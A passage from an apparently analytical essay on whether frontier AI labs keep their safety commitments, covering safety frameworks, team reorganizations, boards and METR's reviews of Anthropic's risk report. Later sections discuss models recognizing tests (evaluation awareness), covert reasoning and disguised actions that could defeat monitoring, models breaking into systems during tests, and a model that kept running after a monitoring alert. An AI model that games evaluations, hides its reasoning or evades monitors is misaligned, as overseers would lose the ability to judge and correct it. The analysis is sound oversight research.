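| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release above 50 percent on MASK | Unmet |
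| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment | Quietly unmet, on the more natural reading |
| Google, Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a large improvement | Impossible to tell |
| Anthropic, promise to pause, February 2026 | A pause if safeguards fell short | Openly revised |
| OpenAI, pause from late July 2026 | No clear requirement to pause | Practice stricter than the rule |
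| OpenAI, Astra slowdown, August 2026 | A halt until it had specified Critical standards | Prompted action, but impossible to tell if fully followed |
| OpenAI, monitoring alert, September 20, 2026 | A pause if staff could not dismiss the alert in 30 minutes | Unmet, but reported |
| OpenAI, pause from September 20, 2026 | No clear requirement to pause | Practice stricter than the rule |

These cases can't be used to estimate how often labs keep their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and a lab that quietly follows a burdensome rule may never make the news. The rules in the table that labs clearly followed or partly followed were ones that let them proceed once they had added safeguards. None of the cases clearly shows a lab abandoning a model, or stopping work on it for a long time, because its framework required it.

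In each disputed case, the lab interpreted its own commitment. OpenAI decided what its wording meant, xAI decided which models its limit covered, and Google decided which evaluations counted. These episodes only partly fit the previous section's prediction that labs would be less reliable about judgements outsiders can't check, because xAI exceeded a benchmark limit that was public and easy to check.

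### Is open revision a form of decoupling?

Anthropic's revision can be read as the opposite of decoupling, because a company that ignored its policy would have no need to rewrite it. Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place, enjoyed the resulting legitimacy and declared each new model safe enough. Meyer and Rowan would have expected something like this, because an organization loses legitimacy when it admits that a structure doesn't suit its work. Anthropic instead admitted the mismatch and took the criticism.

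Karnofsky's account strengthens this argument. If the threat of a pause was distorting judgements about what models could do, removing it may have made those judgements more honest. The public may therefore have gained more reliable information about the models, although it lost a strong promise.

A lab that revises each safety rule shortly before it becomes burdensome would have a perfect compliance record, even though its policy never constrained what it did. This worry is more than theoretical, since SaferAI found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time.

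Openly revising a commitment still gives people notice, unlike quietly breaching it. Critics could attack Anthropic's decision within days, legislators could stop relying on the old promise, and employees who had joined because of it could reconsider.

The timing and direction of a revision help to show whether a policy constrains a lab. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause when none of its models was near the Critical level, and it stated in advance how it would use the clause. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, which looks more like changing the rule to suit the case at hand. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause falls somewhere between these two cases. As far as the public knew, no pause was due in February 2026, but Karnofsky's description of the pressure suggests that people inside the company could already imagine one.

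It is hard to judge whether a framework is getting stricter or weaker, because a single revision can loosen one rule and tighten another. Anthropic gave up a promise that could have stopped its main business, and its current policy commits it to regular Risk Reports, which are much less of a burden. If labs keep replacing demanding commitments to act with easier commitments to report, their frameworks could grow longer and more transparent while constraining them less.

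Fear of the law might also lead a company to rewrite a rule it would otherwise ignore. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation of their own frameworks, but developers can change the text. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's February revision well. According to Gallagher, the company had already written a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law, so its promise to pause was not legally binding. Anthropic rewrote the promise anyway, perhaps to protect its reputation, because its staff would have objected to ignoring it, or because its leaders took it too seriously to leave it in place once they no longer meant to keep it.

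## Safety teams and boards: formal authority and actual influence

In the disputed cases, each lab interpreted its own safety rule, so it matters who inside the company interprets the rule and who can overrule that interpretation. A safety team with a charter, a budget and a respected leader may still lose every argument about a release date. A board may have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but be unable to keep the dismissal in force.

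### What ethics workers reported around 2022

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed inside account of ethics work at technology companies and predates the labs' safety frameworks. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on ethics or "responsible AI" at these companies, which ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues saw ethics workers.

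Most of the ethics workers found product teams friendly but rarely had the authority to require a change. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money, including what it would take to replace a biased dataset. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a product. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias. The ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One of them very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

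Ethics workers found it harder to persuade colleagues because companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's job was to prove that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody could tell them.

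Frequent reorganizations were especially damaging because people without formal authority depend on relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Raising concerns could also be personally risky. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

The study can't show how common these experiences were. Ali and her co-authors approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, or the most worried may have stayed silent.

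Ali and colleagues call the situation a decoupling of policies, practices and outcomes. The label is reasonable, because the companies had published ethical principles that had little influence on product decisions. But most interviewees also said their companies lacked formal processes. Only a few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. If a company has never given its ethics staff the right to block a launch, their failure to block one is consistent with its formal structure.

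### Do these findings apply to catastrophic-risk teams?

Teams that work on catastrophic risk at AI labs have more formal authority than most of these ethics workers did. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires managers to consult the safety staff before releasing a highly capable model. Safety researchers also tend to have the same technical training as the people who build the models, which should help them win arguments about how a model works.

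The difficulty with metrics has changed less. Capability thresholds give engineers something like the target they used to ask for, but prevented catastrophes are still much harder to count than launch revenue. Launch pressure may even have grown. In a July 2026 memo that Wired's Maxwell Zeff obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly".

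It is unclear whether raising concerns has become safer. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, a protection the 2022 interviewees lacked. Yet OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If OpenAI's account is right, it dismissed them for misconduct rather than dissent. But colleagues who can't check that account may still become more careful about what they say.

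### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

The finding about reorganization carries over most clearly, at least to OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. By December it had three safety teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment worked on future systems, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of the most capable models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the Preparedness team a formal place in decisions by setting it up together with the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

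OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the Superalignment team's work over four years. This promise was unusually concrete. A share of computing power is a better commitment than a mission statement because staff can measure it and the company must give up computing power it could use to build products.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised and that management had turned down requests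 for more.

Whether OpenAI broke this promise depends partly on its wording. The company had four years to provide the computing power, so a shortage in the first year was not strictly a breach. The promise also covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, which became a smaller share of its total as it acquired more chips. OpenAI could in principle have kept the promise through other teams that did similar research, and outsiders can't settle the question without figures on how much computing power those teams used. But if the accounts of refused requests are accurate, OpenAI's practice was already departing from the promise while the team existed, which would be a case of policy–practice decoupling.

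Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. That October, Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go.

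In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, gave its members other jobs and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam resigned in July. He was one of several senior safety and ethics staff who left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

In the largest reorganization, also in July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

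A dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team began within weeks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, had moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

This history does not fit well with the idea that safety teams exist only for show. A team that only provided legitimacy would cost fairly little to keep, and closing it would bring bad publicity for little gain, yet OpenAI repeatedly closed such teams despite the publicity. Perhaps the teams had some real influence, because they used resources or raised objections that managers found inconvenient. Or perhaps the company got enough legitimacy from its framework and its board committee and no longer needed separate teams. The explanation may also be more ordinary: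 a company growing this fast reorganizes everything, and reporters notice when the change affects safety. Gizmodo makes a similar point in a timeline of the departures, and finds no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

### A lost team or closer ties to development?

On one reading, OpenAI lost important advantages of a separate safety team in the summer of 2026. Such a team can compare dangers across subjects, for instance by checking whether a model's skill at hacking also makes it easier to steal information about pathogens. Its members' promotions don't depend on the person who has to deliver the next model. When the team makes a mistake, regulators and journalists know whom to ask. TNW emphasizes that no single team had the whole picture after the change.

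The other reading is that OpenAI tied safety work more closely to development. Chen told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is consistent with the experience of the ethics workers of 2022, who had the most success when a product team consulted them at the design stage. TNW criticizes the change but concedes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them.

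Some of OpenAI's later conduct supports this more favourable reading. It was still applying the framework's thresholds in August, when it slowed work on Astra. In September it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That month it also proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would start safety review during training instead of just before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release.

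The evidence rules out the most pessimistic view, that the reorganization left nobody able to stop a release. It doesn't show that the new arrangement works better than the old one would have. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's executives had strong reason to be cautious however the company was organized. Heidecke's old group and the Preparedness team might have reached the same decisions about Astra, or reached them sooner.

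In August, TNW proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did announce its September pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But this tests candour better than it tests the safety staff's influence, because an executive worried about reputation could order and announce a pause that the safety staff had never asked for.

Records of disagreements would be much better evidence of which reading is right. Suppose a specialist in biological risk thinks a model needs two more months of testing and the research leader wants to launch. If safety work is now closer to development, the specialist should have had access to the model well before the launch date, and the objection should reach the Safety Advisory Group in writing. If OpenAI has lost an independent team, specialists should raise fewer objections, or managers responsible for the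 launch should soften the objections before passing them on. The evaluators that OpenAI agreed to embed in November might be able to observe this if their agreements let them see internal assessments as well as finished models.

Both readings could be partly true, since specialists may see models earlier than before but have less freedom to object to them. If so, the ethics workers' experience suggests that authority would matter more than timing, because early advice is still easy to ignore if the adviser can't insist on it.

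### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

If management has the final word on safety advice, only a board can overrule management. The most dramatic attempt by any AI lab's board to do so came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit then controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Investors could not choose the directors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

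On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Five days after the dismissal, he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

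Fortune describes the old board as safety-focused and notes that Altman had earlier berated one director, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. Even so, the board's dismissal of Altman was probably not a direct attempt to stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's later account had a different emphasis, alleging that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

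If Toner is right, the directors could not tell whether the company's practice matched the safety structures they oversaw, and despite their legal authority they were little better informed than the public. Altman's defenders could reply that WilmerHale reviewed the evidence and found that his conduct did not require his removal. The disagreement remains publicly unresolved, partly because OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

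The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, so policy–practice decoupling is a poor description of what went wrong. They failed because the company could not function without its employees and the suppliers of its computing power, who did not accept the decision. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the board had legal authority but too little legitimacy within its own field. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares depended on investors' confidence in the company.

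One failure is weak evidence that no board can restrain an AI lab. A board that published specific safety reasons, prepared a successor and won over senior researchers might have lasted longer. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also among the most extreme steps a board can take, and employees would have less reason to threaten to resign over a six-week delay to one model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

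OpenAI's board later acquired a more limited power of this kind. When it created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Altman, the chief executive, who thus helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By February 2025 the committee could delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved", according to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, it also oversees management's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

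OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the formal authority of its safety committee. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the corporation's shares and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Before going ahead, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the plan. The committee stayed with the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own criteria. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

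These terms are stronger than anything in OpenAI's safety framework, which the company can rewrite when it likes. Their weak point is that the nonprofit and the corporation had almost the same directors at the time of the restructuring. The exception was Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's board and attended the corporation's meetings as an observer. Directors who have approved a launch plan on one board may be reluctant to reject it on the other.

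The committee's influence is hard to assess from the Astra decisions, because OpenAI announced them as company decisions. The committee may have insisted on them, or it may have learned of them after management had made them. Even an absence of vetoes would be ambiguous. Managers may not propose poorly tested models because they know the committee would reject them, or the committee may approve everything. Minutes showing that management withdrew or changed a proposal after the committee's questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

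### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can change who supervises management by electing a majority of the directors, but this power works too slowly to stop an imminent release. The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and elected the former Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings a year later.

The trust has therefore used its main power, although it left one of its seats vacant while the company prepared to go public. A short vacancy may only mean the trustees were looking for the right person.

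When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it disclosed that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experimental structure failed. The precaution is sensible because trustees can be wrong and nobody elects them. But it also means the trust might lose its powers in the situation it exists for, when most investors want something that conflicts with the mission.

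In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which comes close to a test of this structure. Version 2.2 of its policy required the board to approve changes and consult the trust about them, so the people formally responsible for the mission could object before the company dropped its most demanding commitment. The trustees may have agreed with management that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good, objected in private, or had little influence. Determining which would require an account of the consultation.

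### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no comparable body of its own, though its founders tried to get one. They made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, to review its response when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Their members probably understand the models better than most outside directors would, but they work for the company whose plans they review. The board above them is the ordinary board of DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of shareholder votes.

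At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. Directors can advise him, but he could replace them if they tried to dismiss him. Meta's safety framework leaves decisions about risky models to senior leaders. Strict enforcement depends on whether Zuckerberg believes in the framework, because nobody could enforce it against him.

Elon Musk's xAI moved away from special safety governance. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, but had dropped that status by May 2024. Its 2025 safety framework makes particular employees responsible for particular risks but doesn't create an independent body that could overrule management.

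| Company | Body outside management with a special role in safety | Recorded use of its power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | Nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed him, then reversed the decision within five days |
| OpenAI since 2025 | Nonprofit's committee that can halt a release | OpenAI has presented its delays as company decisions |
| Anthropic | Trust that can elect most of the directors | Has elected directors, with one seat vacant in October 2026 |
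| Google DeepMind | None, only internal councils under Alphabet's ordinary board | Not applicable |
| Meta | None, and one person controls most votes | Not applicable |
| xAI in 2025 | None | Not applicable |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 8, 2025, judged that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight. That is harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose documents allow for some independent oversight. It is easier to defend as a judgment of how those powers have been used, because the public has not seen a special safety body at either company stop management from releasing a model.

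### Do boards resemble one another less than safety frameworks do?

The five companies' boards appear to differ more than their safety frameworks. All five have a framework, and METR found all nine of its common elements in every one except xAI's. But the companies differ widely in who outside management can stop a dangerous release. No one has scored the boards on a list like METR's, so this comparison is a judgement based on a few conspicuous features. A list that included audit committees and independent directors would make the boards look more alike, because stock exchanges and investors expect almost any large company to have them.

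The companies' safety frameworks converged but their boards did not, which helps test the claim of isomorphism. Similar problems alone don't explain the difference, because the companies face similar dangers and the question of who can stop a release is equally pressing for all of them. Outside pressure was stronger on frameworks than on boards. Governments at Seoul asked for frameworks by a certain date, and METR supplied examples. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and on industry best practices. A company that wanted to redesign its board had no such template or deadline. Structures became similar where outsiders asked for similarity, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect.

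Another explanation is that labs can adopt a framework more easily than they can change who holds power. A lab can write a framework in a few months and revise it later, but to give outsiders power over a release it has to change its charter or share structure, and the people who would lose control usually have to agree. Zuckerberg, for example, can publish a framework without giving up any votes. On this view, the labs converged on the structures that left their leaders in charge. Both explanations could be true, but the second makes the similarity between frameworks less reassuring, since companies may have agreed to them because they were easy to revise.

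Each lab's history also left it with arrangements that its rivals could not easily copy. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic's founders designed a trust for a company that would need billions of dollars from investors, and Google DeepMind became a subsidiary before AI safety was a widespread public concern.

Governance structures have converged at some labs and diverged at others. OpenAI's restructuring brought it closer to Anthropic, since both are now public benefit corporations in which a mission-focused body can choose most or all of the directors. The pressure on OpenAI was largely coercive, coming from investors who wanted ordinary shares and two attorneys general who wanted the mission protected. xAI gave up its benefit status without comparable resistance. The two labs that converged were the ones with a charitable or public mission that outsiders could hold them to.

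The voluntary agreement with the White House in December 2026 provides a better test, because it calls for board reviews by agreed dates at companies with very different owners. If a lack of pressure was the obstacle, their boards should soon take on similar safety duties. The companies will probably hold the reviews without changing who can stop a release if the obstacle was control.

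## When safety procedures are followed but may not make models safe

A company can hold every board review it promised and still have models as dangerous as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy but doing so has little connection to the policy's goal. A critic can expose policy–practice decoupling, in which the policy doesn't govern the work, by showing that a lab broke its own rule. Means–ends decoupling is harder to expose because the lab will have records of doing everything it promised.

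### How monitoring can move the gap

The organizations Meyer and Rowan described could ignore their own rules because nobody looked closely. Bromley and Powell argue that this has become harder because demands for accountability and transparency have spread, and organizations face pressure to align practice with policy in more areas, from protecting nature to keeping employees happy. But an inspector can usually confirm that a procedure took place more easily than that it worked. Monitoring can therefore close the gap between policy and practice while leaving a gap between practice and results.

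Jabbouri and colleagues give the example of the British police, which adopted a policy of part-time working. A 2015 study found that the number of part-time positions rose only slightly.

Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling where organizations try to monitor and evaluate work whose methods have an unclear relationship to its goals. A hospital that makes its surgeons wash their hands can count infections before and after, but a company that sends its managers on an ethics course can't similarly count the misconduct it prevented. AI labs face growing pressure to document their safety work, and its results are very hard to see, so means–ends decoupling should be a particular danger for them.

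### Four combinations

A procedure can fail because nobody carries it out or because it doesn't work, and the two failures are independent of each other.

| | Effective when carried out | Ineffective or uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Carried out** | Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which its chief executive credits with blocking potential misuse | Anthropic's task-based tests of automated AI research, on which its models had reached the top of the scale by August 2026 |
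| **Not carried out** | Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological dangers, during an eleven-month gap that it overlooked | xAI's honesty limit, which it did not apply to a coding model and which may have had little relevance to one |

The evidence for the top left cell comes from a post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Blocking a suspicious request is a real effect, but it doesn't show that the person would otherwise have built a weapon.

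The two examples on the right of the table and the one at the bottom left also fit their categories less neatly than the table suggests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document of that name, describes both the gap in the filters and the tests that had reached their ceiling. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so it is better described as failed implementation than as decoupling. After finding it, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk, though not above "low". If xAI had obeyed its honesty limit, it would have held back a model, but this might not have made anyone safer.

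The tests of automated research show that a procedure can lose its value even when a lab follows it faithfully. If models improve while a test stays the same until every new model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a model that is slightly better than the last from one that is far better.

Some sociologists doubt that this counts as decoupling. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) ask whether the newer concept still fits the theory it came from. The worry is reasonable, since many procedures fail simply because they are badly designed, and calling them decoupled adds nothing. The concept is more useful when an organization keeps a procedure mainly because outsiders expect it, even after its own staff have reason to doubt that it works. A saturated test is an ordinary technical problem if the lab replaces it,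 but continuing to report its scores as reassurance is closer to means–ends decoupling. Anthropic is somewhere in between, because it continued to rate the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

### Why it is hard to tell what works

The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so labs can't tell whether a procedure works by counting them. Suppose a procedure would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 percent to half a percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95 percent likely with the procedure and 90 percent likely without it. A lab that went ten years without one would have learned almost nothing about whether the procedure worked, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

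Labs use tests as proxies for how dangerous a model is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

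Two reasonable proxies can also give conflicting results for the same model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, compares two measurements of an unreleased system called Model 2. On a broad index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which would be about a month of normal progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and didn't bother to give it many general skills. If so, both numbers could be accurate, but a lab that had tied its safeguards to the broad index would have seen little reason to act.

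A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness may have weakened the results of the alignment tests. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

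Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replied that it undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. A harmless model will pass whether or not it recognizes the test, and a model with dangerous aims will probably pass too if it is skilled enough to recognize the test. A good result is therefore much more reassuring about clumsy misalignment than about the skilled kind that people fear most.

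### Ethics procedures that left products much the same

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is the best study of procedures that are followed but have little effect. It draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The study is now partly out of date because it was published when only a few labs had safety frameworks and no law required one.

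These ethics workers had built ethics checks into the product release process, standardized the documentation and made technical tools that engineers could reuse. In the interviews from around 2022 described earlier, most ethics workers still lacked formal processes, and getting each concern addressed depended on how persuasive someone was.

Yet Ahlawat and her co-authors found "significant decoupling between practices and changes in product direction". Ethics workers had no authority over products, depended on support from senior leaders and struggled to explain harms that hadn't happened yet. Their aims also conflicted with those of product teams, which wanted certain features by certain dates. They could often get a change by arguing that a regulator would require it or that it would make the product work better, but concerns that fitted neither argument usually led to no change.

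The two sets of interviews look like the shift that Bromley and Powell described, in which companies adopt real procedures but the gap reappears between those procedures and their intended effects. But the samples are small and include different people at different companies, so they can't establish a trend. Ahlawat and colleagues also measured influence on products, which is only a step towards making them safe, because a product team could accept every recommendation and still release something harmful.

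Safety staff at AI labs have more formal authority than these ethics workers did, but they may find it even harder to explain speculative harms. An ethics worker could point to people a biased algorithm had already hurt, while a specialist in catastrophic risk is usually arguing about something that has never happened.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is the most detailed public attempt by a lab to show that its safety work adds up to an acceptable risk. According to Mowshowitz's account of the misalignment section, Anthropic divided the risk by type of misalignment and broke each type into three factors:

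expected harm = p × h × u

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Alignment training should lower *p*, and monitoring should lower *u*. If a model can't do much, *h* will be small whatever the lab does.

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the limits of its models. Its first claim was that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without leaving a visible trace and at disguising their actions. The company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong, which makes the evidence about hidden abilities more important than anything else in the section. But that evidence comes from tests, which a model with hidden abilities might recognize as tests.

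Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company changed its rating because its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from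 the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It matters which of these reasons keeps the risk low, because safeguards can keep working as models become more capable, while the protection that comes from models' limited abilities will fade. If METR is right, much of the present safety comes from those limits. Under the formula, a model that could do ten times as much harm would create ten times the expected harm unless training or monitoring improved as well.

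The reviewers found only that Anthropic had not convincingly shown that its safeguards work, and the safeguards may still work well. The finding is awkward for the company because the report was meant to explain why the risk was acceptable. Anthropic carried out the procedure and reached a conclusion that informed outsiders accept, but they accept it largely for reasons that don't depend on the company's safety work.

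Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after the company's feedback, but changed none of their conclusions. The closest Anthropic comes to an answer is the list of limitations in its own report, where it concedes that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Those concessions overlap with much of METR's criticism. Mowshowitz complains that at several points Anthropic accepts a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

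The section on automated research drew similar criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Such a threshold is useful only if a lab can tell when it has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

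### Can more procedure mean less control?

Bromley and Powell predicted that organizations that try hard to monitor work whose effects they can't see will develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their main goals. AI labs show signs of all three. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams repeatedly, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework in under three years. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and describes new thresholds for automated research and novel biological weapons.

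But labs that were learning quickly would also revise their rules often, so it would help to know why they change them. Mowshowitz expects a lab to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed it. If that is right, labs are guided more by their own judgement of the danger than by the procedure. This could make them safer in some cases than following their rules would, but Mowshowitz still thinks they should honour thresholds that seem silly, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons why a rule shouldn't count.

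*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes the stronger claim that adding formal governance can reduce an organization's control over its AI systems. This "inversion" is worse than ordinary decoupling, in which a useless committee leaves the work as it was.

Frimpong proposes that this happens in four ways. Authority fragments across compliance, legal, ethics and security departments. Symbolic bodies multiply but have no power to stop a deployment. Control passes to outside vendors while the organization stays responsible for the results. Intervention slows down because nobody is sure who may act. The effect should be strongest where the technology is complex, vendors are important and the people in charge of governance were already weak.

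The paper offers an argument but no new evidence. Frimpong says it doesn't test causal relationships and calls its six propositions exploratory. It draws on older research into bureaucracy and on findings that AI governance staff are often only advisers. But weak advisers may fail to help without reducing the organization's control. Showing inversion would require evidence that the organization had more control before it added them. The hypothesis also mainly concerns banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that buy AI from others. AI labs build their own models, so they should be less exposed to losing control to vendors.

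The labs' record on this is mixed. The OpenAI model that kept running after a monitoring alert in September 2026 may have done so because authority was slow and confused, but without the monitoring there might have been no alert. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, a formal threshold seems to have helped it act faster.

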